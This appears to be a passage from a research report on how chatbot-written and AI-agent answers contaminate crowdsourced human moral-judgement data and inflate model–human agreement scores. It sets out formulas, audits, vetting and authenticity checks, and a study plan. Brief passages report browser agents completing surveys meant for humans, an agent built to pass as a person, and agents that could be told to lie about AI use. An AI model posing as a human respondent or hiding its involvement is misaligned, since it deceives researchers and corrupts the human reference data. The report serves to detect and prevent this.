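Older studies suggest that models share broad priorities but differ in detail. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) found that models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini families all put most weight on care and fairness and rarely chose loyalty or sanctity, but their preferences changed with the wording of a dilemma. A worker who rephrases a question may therefore get a different answer from the one the researcher gets. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) found a partly shared core of moral reasoning and a continuous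 range of differences around it.

Early chatbots were less alike than today's. *The Moral Turing Test* (2024) found that models differed from people and from one another, and that one version of GPT-3.5 was much more likely to accept an action when the scenario did not make the model personally responsible. If workers used GPT-3.5 in 2023, their answers may inflate the scores of today's models less than answers from a recent chatbot would.

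### Which data are exposed

The table applies the formulas to published rates of model use, assuming that workers used the model under test and that the rates apply to individual answers.

| Data | Model use (%) | A 20-point gap becomes | A correlation of 0.50 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific, all kinds of study (Sehgal and colleagues) | 1 | 19.8 | 0.51 |
| Prolific, studies with written answers (Asher and colleagues) | 9 | 18.2 | 0.57 |
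| Summaries of medical abstracts (Veselovsky and colleagues) | 33 | 13.4 | 0.75 |
| Mechanical Turk, short survey (Xu and Malkin) | 84 | 3.2 | 0.99 |

For ratings, the 84 percent in the Mechanical Turk row is closer to an upper limit than an estimate, because many of the workers whom Xu and Malkin flagged seem to have ticked the multiple-choice options themselves. Even so, data on values from unvetted Mechanical Turk workers after 2022 are hard to trust, since half that rate would still shrink a 20-point gap to under 12 points.

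Ratings from ordinary Prolific studies look much safer. Sehgal and colleagues found AI help with a bounded response in roughly 0.5 percent of all submissions, about half of the AI-assisted ones, and the share of individual ratings was probably lower still. Even if other chatbots and undetected use made the true figure four times as high, a 20-point gap would shrink only to 19.6 points. AI agents could shrink it further. If they made up 3.7 percent of Prolific respondents, as one reading of the tests by Zhang, Walatka and colleagues suggests, they alone would reduce a 20-point gap to 19.3 points.

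Studies that compare people's written explanations of their moral judgements with a model's are more exposed to this problem than studies that compare only ratings. Writing is the task people most often hand over to models, and models' explanations closely resemble one another. The problem extends beyond research on values. Of the 100 researchers in the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues who had collected free text from crowdworkers, 58 had done so to evaluate model output.

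The formulas do not apply when a worker has a chatbot invent a dilemma but other people judge it themselves, because the recorded judgements are still human. But the benchmark may contain more of the situations that models tend to generate and fewer of the odd predicaments that real people get into. Models' judgements might match people's more often in those familiar situations, though this is speculation.

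The date of collection matters most. ETHICS, Social Chemistry 101 and the human judgements in *When to Make Exceptions* (2022) predate ChatGPT and are almost certainly free of model-written answers. *When to Make Exceptions* tested whether models can predict when people accept breaking a rule, such as the one against cutting in line. In one of its studies, researchers recruited 72 Mechanical Turk workers in July 2021 and kept the 48 who answered the control questions correctly.

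### Audits of value and preference data

Few researchers have checked value data for model-written answers, and their checks cover only text. Kirk and colleagues collected PRISM (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024) in November and December 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared. They asked participants not to use language models and warned that those who did would not be paid, but took no technical measures to prevent it. They then drew 100 texts at random, including self-descriptions and comments on the models' replies. One author read them all and judged that people had written every one.

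They also ran the 46 texts of more than 50 words through a detector, which scored 35 of them at 1 percent or less. A second author read the other 11 and again found none written by a model. One comment that both readers considered clearly human had scored 88 percent.

Finding no cases in 100 texts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4 percent, and the rate could be higher if the readers missed some. Participants' prompts to the models averaged only 13 words, which gives a reader or a detector very little to judge. The check also didn't cover PRISM's numerical ratings, which matter most to anyone using the dataset to compare models.

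Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) ran a larger check in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*. They asked people on Prolific to judge dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly, and invited them to explain their answers. The detector GPTZero flagged explanations from 21 of the 1,542 people who wrote one (1.4 percent), and the researchers removed 14 of those people. The check could not cover people who wrote nothing. If models supplied 1.4 percent of the verdicts, a 20-point gap between human and model verdicts would shrink to 19.7 points.

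In *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026) screened Prolific participants with the detector Pangram and a record of how they entered their text. They excluded 293 of 840 people for failed attention and comprehension checks as well as suspected AI use, so the total can't be used to estimate how many used a model.

Audits of preference data have looked for faults other than model-written answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined inconsistent answers in two datasets of the kind developers use to train models on human ratings. For 18.6 percent of prompts, dropping the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether a response was harmful. This filter might not remove people who copied a model, since the model's steady answers could make them look unusually consistent.

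Some creators of preference datasets have dealt openly with model use. Contributors to *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) wrote and ranked replies for an AI assistant under guidelines that forbade pasting from ChatGPT. The organisers banned people who did it anyway and filtered out suspicious replies, but acknowledged that the filters could not catch everything. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), by contrast, let human annotators consult leading models. That may help annotators catch factual errors, but it makes their preferences a poor independent standard for judging similar models.

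Researchers could audit ratings even when workers write no text. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) measure how much a worker's answers agree with other workers' answers beyond what a model could supply. Among scenarios that the model calls "wrong", an honest worker's answers will match another worker's more often on the same scenario, which both have read, than on two different ones. A worker who copies the model answers "wrong" every time, so the two rates are equal and the worker scores zero.

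The method worked well on toxicity and preference labels when the researchers added simulated cheaters, but they did not estimate how many real cheaters the data contained. It could also mistake unusual people for cheaters, since someone whose sincere views are unrelated to anyone else's would score about zero.

No published study appears to have removed model-written answers from a value dataset and measured how far the agreement scores fell. The size of the inflation must therefore be inferred from contamination rates and the formulas.

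### An experiment with visible suggestions

The closest measurement comes from an experiment that deliberately showed annotators a model's answers. For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) hired people on Prolific to label quotes from community conversations about health and vaccination with themes such as mistrust or family influence. Five people labelled each of 200 quotes. Some worked unaided, and others saw labels that GPT-4 had suggested.

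By majority vote, unaided annotators chose 40 percent of the labels that GPT-4 had picked. Among annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions, this rose to between 81 and 87 percent, depending on how the page displayed them. Disagreement with GPT-4 therefore fell from 60 percent to between 13 and 19 percent, the same drop that would occur if GPT-4 had supplied 68 to 78 percent of the answers and unaided annotators had supplied the rest.

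Schroeder and colleagues measured agreement with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels it finds. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against unaided annotators and 0.79 against those who had seen its suggestions. Llama 3.1, from Meta, scored 0.44 against unaided annotators but 0.62 against GPT-4's own labels, so annotators who copied GPT-4's answers would have raised Llama's score too.

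Ordinary checks would not have revealed the influence. Annotators who saw suggestions worked no faster than the others and failed comprehension questions at a similar rate. The influence also changed what the data seemed to show about the speakers. Unaided annotators found four quotes in which someone based a vaccination decision on data, while those who saw GPT-4's suggestions found 19.

Every assisted annotator saw a suggestion for every quote, which is much heavier exposure than in any ordinary survey. The annotators were also identifying themes, a task in which a suggestion can point out something they had missed, whereas people may hold on to their moral opinions more firmly. The experiment confirms that people adopt a model's answers and that this inflates the model's score, but it cannot show how much inflation existing value data contain.

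### Other causes of high agreement

A model can agree closely with human answers because they were in its training data. Computer scientists also call this data contamination, although the problem is in the model's training data and the human answers may be genuine. ETHICS has been public since 2020, so later models may have learned its labels. *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (2024) criticises many comparisons between models and crowdworkers because the correct labels were online before ChatGPT's training data ended in September 2021. This problem therefore most affects older datasets, which are also the least likely to contain model-written answers.

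Psychological questionnaires have also leaked into training data. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four widely used questionnaires and found that the models could reproduce items, apply the scoring rules and adjust their answers to reach a target score. But being able to do this doesn't necessarily enable a model to predict how people answer a questionnaire, and the study did not measure how much the contamination changes a model's results.

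Fish and colleagues provide some evidence that models do more than repeat memorised questionnaire answers. They gave models a standard questionnaire about risk-taking that is almost certainly in their training data, then asked them to choose between bolder and more cautious replies to dilemmas that Prolific participants had just written about their own lives. Across 29 models, the questionnaire score correlated at about 0.53 with a preference for bolder advice. Memorised answers alone would be unlikely to predict choices about new dilemmas. The study was about attitudes to risk, so the result might not hold for moral questionnaires.

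People may also have come to think or write more like models. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports an experiment in which advice for or against sacrificing one life to save five influenced people's judgements, whether or not it came with an argument. Moral judgements can shift even without advice. When Chen and colleagues showed people only how Reddit users had divided over a dilemma, 15.9 percent of judgements changed or became less confident, compared with 5.3 percent when people saw nothing about other users' opinions.

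Someone who picked up an opinion from a chatbot last month and now sincerely holds it is giving their own answer. Their agreement with the model is real, and a researcher who wants to know what people think today should count it. But the researcher should not conclude that the model learned the opinion from people, because the person got it from the model. In *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, Lin warns of a further loop, in which model-shaped survey answers end up in the training data of future models.

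### A rerun with verified people

Researchers could tell these explanations apart by repeating a benchmark with people who cannot consult a chatbot, for example in a supervised room without phones. They would randomly assign volunteers to answer at home or under supervision, so that the two groups differed only in setting. The supervised group would also judge scenarios that had never been online. The published items should include some that people had answered before ChatGPT existed.

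The table shows how well a model should agree with each set of answers if one explanation accounts for most of the agreement.

| Explanation | At home, published items | Supervised, published items | Supervised, new items | Before ChatGPT, published items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model wrote some of the answers | High | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| The model saw the published answers in training | High | High | Lower | High |
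| People have come to think like models | High | High | High | Lower |
| The model has learned what people think | High | High | High | High |

The new scenarios must be as difficult as the old ones. Otherwise, a fall in agreement could just mean that people disagree more about the new ones. Opinions also change for reasons unrelated to AI, so a difference between old and new answers is better evidence of a model's influence if it is largest among people who use chatbots heavily.

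Supervision may also make people more careful, which could raise agreement and hide the effect of removing model-written answers. But random answers pull each result towards 50 percent, while model-written ones pull it towards the model's own figure. If h is the share of supervised people who say "wrong", and a share c of the answers given at home are random, then

home share − h = p(m − h) + c(½ − h).

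With enough yes/no items, a regression can estimate p and c separately. It works on ticked answers and doesn't require judging whether any particular person cheated. Researchers should split the supervised group in two and use a different half on each side of the equation, because a chance error in h would otherwise appear on both sides and look like contamination.

By a rough calculation, such a study with 100 items, 500 people in each group and a typical gap of 20 points between people and the model would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points on p. It could detect contamination of 10 percent but could not distinguish a rate of 1 percent from zero.

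## Collecting human value data that models have not written

No single measure keeps careless, fraudulent and model-written answers out of a human reference. Vetting removes people with a record of bad answers, and identity checks make it harder for one person to hold several accounts, but neither stops a conscientious participant from pasting a hard question into a chatbot. According to Northeastern University's *Guidance Preventing Bots and Fraudulent Responses in Online Studies* (2026), prevention often requires using several strategies at once.

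### Vetting workers before the study

CloudResearch ran the best-documented vetting system on Mechanical Turk, starting in 2020. The company tested workers' attention and English, checked their locations and devices, and recorded which workers researchers had barred from their later studies. These private exclusions were informative because researchers rarely rejected work formally. CloudResearch eventually vetted about 165,000 workers and blocked roughly 65,000 of them.

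Psychologists then gave the same survey to about 300 approved workers, 300 blocked workers and 300 open-marketplace workers with approval ratings of at least 95 percent. Asked how much they would pay for a can of soda, 3 percent of the approved group named a price above $20, compared with 19 percent of the open group and 36 percent of the blocked group. The usual difference between answers to the two versions of the trolley problem was large among approved workers and small among blocked ones.

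Rivera, Wilkowski and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Efficacy of a Participant-Vetting Procedure to Improve Data-Quality*, tested vetting on moral and political questionnaires. In an unvetted sample from June 2020, conservatives appeared to care more about social justice than liberals did (a correlation of 0.15). In a vetted sample a month later, the correlation was −0.50, in line with earlier research. After vetting, removing people who failed checks inside the survey raised the average correlation with conservatism only from 0.35 to 0.38. Some authors worked for CloudResearch, but the unaffiliated authors analysed the data.

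Vetting takes the researcher almost no effort, and there is good evidence that it reduces carelessness and foreign fraud. Both tests predate ChatGPT, however, so they do not show that vetted workers write their own answers. Vetting also goes out of date. In *Sunsetting the MTurk Toolkit*, Robinson writes that fraud eventually reached a level where he could not in good faith certify Mechanical Turk as reliable. He is CloudResearch's co-chief executive and was steering customers towards newer products such as Connect, but AI tests by Zhang and colleagues also flagged many of the workers they recruited on Mechanical Turk through CloudResearch.

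### Identity and authenticity checks

Identity checks mainly stop duplicate accounts and false nationalities. Prolific's *Participant vetting and identifiers* describes an outside verification service and more than 110 other checks. Researchers pay nothing extra for these, but participants give up some privacy, and universities may object to the terms. According to the University of Washington's *Prolific user agreement*, the company had not signed a data privacy agreement with the university, so engineering researchers there need their department's approval to use the site. Asking for names and addresses inside the survey is worse, because Pew's voter matching mostly removed good respondents.

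Authenticity checks measure behaviour during the study. Prolific includes its checks for AI-written text and automated browsers at no extra charge. Prolific's *Methodological justification pack* reports that in testing the two checks together had a precision of 98.7 percent, so nearly all flags were correct, and a recall of 78.9 percent, so they missed about a fifth of AI answers.

That precision will be lower in most real surveys, because the published figures imply that AI produced about half of the test answers. Gordon gives a false-positive rate of 0.6 percent for the text check. If 10 of 1,000 participants use a chatbot, a check with these error rates will flag about eight of them and six honest people, a precision of 57 percent. If 90 use one, precision rises to 93 percent, but the check misses 19 chatbot users.

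Prolific backs its bot check with a "100% Human Guarantee" on studies published since 31 March 2026. If the check rates a submission as "low authenticity", Prolific pays the researcher double the submission's cost, including the participant's reward, Prolific's fee and any VAT. It pays within 21 days, in credits that can be used only on Prolific. The guarantee applies only if the researcher switched on the bot check and built the study in Qualtrics, LimeSurvey, Pavlovia or Prolific's own Task Builder. It excludes researchers in Italy, Spain and Brazil. The *100 Human Campaign Terms and Conditions* make Prolific's decisions final and allow it to change or cancel the offer at any time without notice.

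Prolific's guarantee does not cover a "mixed" rating, text pasted from a chatbot, or AI use that the researcher notices independently. Prolific therefore pays nothing when an agent passes the bot check, so a small number of payouts would not show that few agents passed.

Westwood told Retraction Watch that outsiders have not been able to test the tool because the company has not made it available to them. Prolific keeps some checks and thresholds secret so that cheats cannot work around them. A customer could plant agents in their own study, but the terms forbid artificially triggering flags and let Prolific close the account of anyone who does. In Research Live's *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*, Prolific extends an open invitation to Westwood and notes that CloudResearch reports similar accuracy for its own detector. Both companies tested their own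 products, so an independent test is still needed.

Researchers who want a method they can inspect have weaker options. In Gordon's test, a record of mouse movements caught 94 percent of agents and wrongly flagged 4 percent of people, though researchers need to adjust the cutoffs for each survey. Google's reCAPTCHA score caught 96 percent of agents and wrongly flagged 7 percent of people. If 1 percent of respondents were agents, about seven in eight of those flagged by reCAPTCHA would be real people, so a low score is a reason to check a respondent's other answers but not to exclude the respondent.

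### Other sources of respondents

A researcher can also avoid open sign-up altogether, or reuse answers from before chatbots were common. Each alternative gives something up.

| Source | What it keeps out | What the researcher loses |
|---|---|---|
| Panel recruited by address | People who join under false identities for the money | Higher cost, slower recruitment, usually one country |
| Supervised room | Chatbots, agents and borrowed accounts | Reach, speed, staff time, some privacy |
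| Live video | Agents, borrowed accounts and most chatbot use | Staff time, privacy |
| Data from before November 2022 | Answers written by ChatGPT or its successors | Currency, and any choice of questions |

Panels recruited by address had by far the fewest bogus respondents in Pew's comparison. But their members still answer alone at home, where genuine respondents can consult a chatbot as easily as anyone on Prolific.

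Supervising participants addresses chatbot use more directly. Nobody whom Zhang and colleagues watched in person failed the typing test. Browsing other websites was common among Xu and Malkin's online participants, but they did not see it among students who took the survey in person. Student volunteers are cheap, but they took the longest to recruit in the comparison by Douglas and colleagues. Gordon objects that in-person samples are usually less diverse, which matters a great deal in research on values. People may also soften an unpopular opinion when a researcher is in the room.

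On a video call, participants can answer aloud while the researcher records them. Rilla and colleagues regard this as the highest level of verification, but warn that it places demands on staff and that recordings raise privacy concerns. Holding 250 fifteen-minute calls takes a researcher more than 60 hours. In person, one researcher can supervise 20 participants at once.

Data collected before ChatGPT's release cost almost nothing to reuse and can't contain its answers, though some responses may still be careless or fraudulent. They also can't show what people think about later events, and models may have been trained on the published answers. They are most useful as a comparison for new answers to the same questions.

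### Designing the survey

Many guides recommend short tasks. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* advises researchers to keep studies short and engaging, and several researchers in the community survey described below gave the same advice. Xu and Malkin found no sign that a shorter survey reduces AI use, but short tasks are still sensible because tired people answer carelessly.

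A plain request not to use AI takes up only one page of the survey. WU Vienna's guide repeats Prolific's figure that clear reminders can reduce AI-assisted answers by more than 60 percent. But in experiments by Veselovsky and colleagues, an explicit ban had little effect unless the researchers also made copying harder.

The better evidence for asking participants not to use AI comes from tests of AI agents. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin told three commercial browser agents, from Anthropic, Google and Perplexity, to fill in their survey. Google's agent always refused. When the survey did not ask for human answers, the three agents together completed 38 of 90 runs. When it opened by asking participants to agree not to use AI, they completed only seven. Perplexity's agent completed all seven, each time ticking "I cannot guarantee that I will not use AI".

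A question at the end about AI use also worked surprisingly well on agents. Across all versions of the survey, they reported using AI in 61 of the 63 runs they completed. But a user could instruct an agent to lie, and an agent like Westwood's, built to pass as a person, would not report it. The request and the question are still worth including because they take almost no effort to add and stop participants who delegate the survey without trying to hide it.

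Recording keystrokes and pasting is the most useful check on the reasons participants write. It catches pasted text in any language, and it would have exposed Anthropic's agent, which filled in text boxes without producing keyboard events. Xu and Malkin's consent form told participants that the page would record what they typed, where they clicked and how they moved the mouse. A researcher who needs only keystrokes should record only those. Blocking paste is less attractive because it was followed by worse answers on Mechanical Turk.

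Researchers should also fix their exclusion rules before they see the data. Otherwise they can unintentionally be stricter with participants whose answers contradict the hypothesis. Studies of moral disagreement are especially vulnerable to this because an unusual opinion can look like a careless answer.

### What researchers do when they notice AI

In practice, researchers do much less than this. Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed model-written answers. Forty-one of the 44 had expected the problem and 31 had taken precautions, most often a warning (21) or attention checks (19). Ten had disabled copying and pasting. The table shows how the 44 recognised the answers and what they did next. They could give more than one reply.

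| How they noticed | Researchers | What they did | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-like style | 28 | Excluded the answers | 25 |
| Unusually fast completion | 28 | Rejected the submission | 17 |
| Too fluent or generic | 19 | Blocked the worker | 17 |
| Similar answers from several workers | 14 | Took no action against the worker | 13 |
| Formatting marks typical of chatbots | 14 | Kept the answers with a label | 12 |
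| Resemblance to known model output | 13 | Analysed the answers separately | 11 |
| The worker said so | 9 | Withheld payment | 7 |
| Detection software | 5 | Kept the answers as normal | 6 |

Style and speed, the two most common signs of AI use, proved unreliable when researchers tested them. Yet 17 researchers had rejected work, and only nine had heard a worker admit to using AI. Some of the rejected work probably came from honest people.

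The researchers also disagreed about what counts as misuse. Of 120 who gave an opinion, 61 thought some AI help could be acceptable, most often for correcting language, while 14 thought it never was. Participants can hardly be expected to know a researcher's view, so instructions should give examples of what is and isn't allowed.

### Reporting agreement across assumed rates

Some contamination will get past every check. In *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, Lin recommends sensitivity analyses, which show how a result would change under different assumptions about contamination. Velutharambath and colleagues suggest comparing results before and after filtering, but this comparison cannot account for bad answers the filter missed.

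For a yes/no item, the calculation is short. Let r be the recorded share of people who call an act wrong, m the model's share, p the share of answers the model wrote, and c the share that careless people gave at random. The share among people who answered for themselves is then

h = (r − pm − c/2) / (1 − p − c).

Suppose an act is judged wrong in 70 percent of the recorded answers and 90 percent of the model's answers, a measured gap of 20 points. The table gives the true gap, m − h, under different assumptions.

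| Model-written answers | No random answers | 5% random | 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 18.9 | 17.8 |
| 1% | 20.2 | 19.1 | 18.0 |
| 5% | 21.1 | 20.0 | 18.8 |
| 10% | 22.2 | 21.2 | 20.0 |

The two kinds of contamination have opposite effects here, and they cancel exactly when each is 10 percent. A researcher could safely report that the model is 18 to 22 points harsher than people. If workers probably used a different model, that model's share should replace m in the formula for h. If careless people tend to say "yes", their likely rate of "yes" answers should replace the ½.

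Contamination can also change how models rank. Suppose 60 percent of people call an act wrong, compared with 72 percent of model A's answers and 49 percent of model B's. B is closer to people, with a gap of 11 points compared with A's 12. If model A wrote a tenth of the "human" answers, the recorded human share would rise to 61.2 percent, and A would appear closer, with a gap of 10.8 points compared with B's 12.2. A benchmark that ranks models on small differences should therefore state the contamination rate at which the order would change.

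### A plan for 1,000 ratings with reasons

A researcher who wants 1,000 moral ratings, each with a written reason, to compare with a model's could use 40 scenarios with about 25 ratings each. If each participant judges four scenarios, the study needs 250 usable participants. Based on the keystroke estimate from Prolific, about 9 percent of recruits might submit text they did not type, and another 10 percent might be careless. Recruiting 320 people would leave about 259 even if the checks removed everyone in both groups.

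**Recruitment.** The researcher uses a direct panel such as Prolific, with both authenticity checks on. An address-recruited panel would represent the public better, but it would cost more and would not stop chatbot use. Survey marketplaces end up costing far more per good respondent, by Bradley's figures. Paying 320 participants $2.10 each for ten minutes, or $12.60 an hour, costs $672 before the platform's fee.

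**Instructions.** On the first page, the researcher asks people for their own opinions, tells them that rough sentences are welcome, and asks them to agree not to use a chatbot, though spelling checkers are allowed. People can write in whichever language they prefer, which removes an innocent reason for using AI, and the researcher has what they write translated later. The researcher explains the keystroke recording in the consent form.

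Each scenario comes with a factual question that has three possible answers, such as whether the neighbour gave permission to take the bicycle. Someone who clicks at random has an 89 percent chance of missing at least two of the four questions. An attentive person with a 5 percent chance of missing each question has a 1.4 percent chance of missing at least two. These questions replace trick attention checks and test whether people read the part of the scenario that matters. In half the scenarios people are asked whether the act is wrong, and in the other half whether it is acceptable, to expose those who agree with everything.

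**Exclusions.** Before collecting any data, the researcher registers these rules:

- Drop anyone who misses two or more factual questions, or whom the bot check rates as "low authenticity".
- Drop anyone who pastes at least ten words from outside the survey, or types far too little for the length of the answer, in two or more reasons.
- If this happens in only one reason, drop that reason and its rating.
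- Never drop anyone for their opinion, their writing style or a text detector's score.

Under the last rule, researchers pay everyone who finishes in apparent good faith, including people whose answers they exclude from the analysis, because the checks are not accurate enough to justify withholding money. This protects people with minority moral views and people writing in a second language.

To verify the data, the researcher then invites 60 randomly chosen participants who passed every check, and 15 whom the typing rule flagged, to a fifteen-minute video call, and pays them $5 each. The calls take about 19 hours and cost $375. Participants explain two of their earlier ratings, judge two new scenarios aloud, and say whether they used AI, knowing that the answer won't affect their pay. The interviewer doesn't know who was flagged. The researcher uses the 15 calls to estimate roughly how often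 the typing rule flags honest people, and the 60 calls to estimate how much contamination remains.

If one of the 60 used a chatbot for the answers, the estimated rate is 1.7 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from nearly zero to 9 percent. If none did, the true rate could still be 6 percent. People who used a chatbot may also decline the call or make up a convincing reason, so the researcher reports how many people declined and repeats the analysis counting everyone who declined as contaminated.

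The researcher publishes the agreement score with and without exclusions, and recalculates it for contamination rates from zero to 9 percent. A measured gap of 20 points corresponds to a true gap of 20 to 22 over that range, ignoring carelessness. The online data are good enough if the study's conclusion holds across the whole range. Otherwise, another online sample of the same kind won't help, and the money is better spent on a supervised group.
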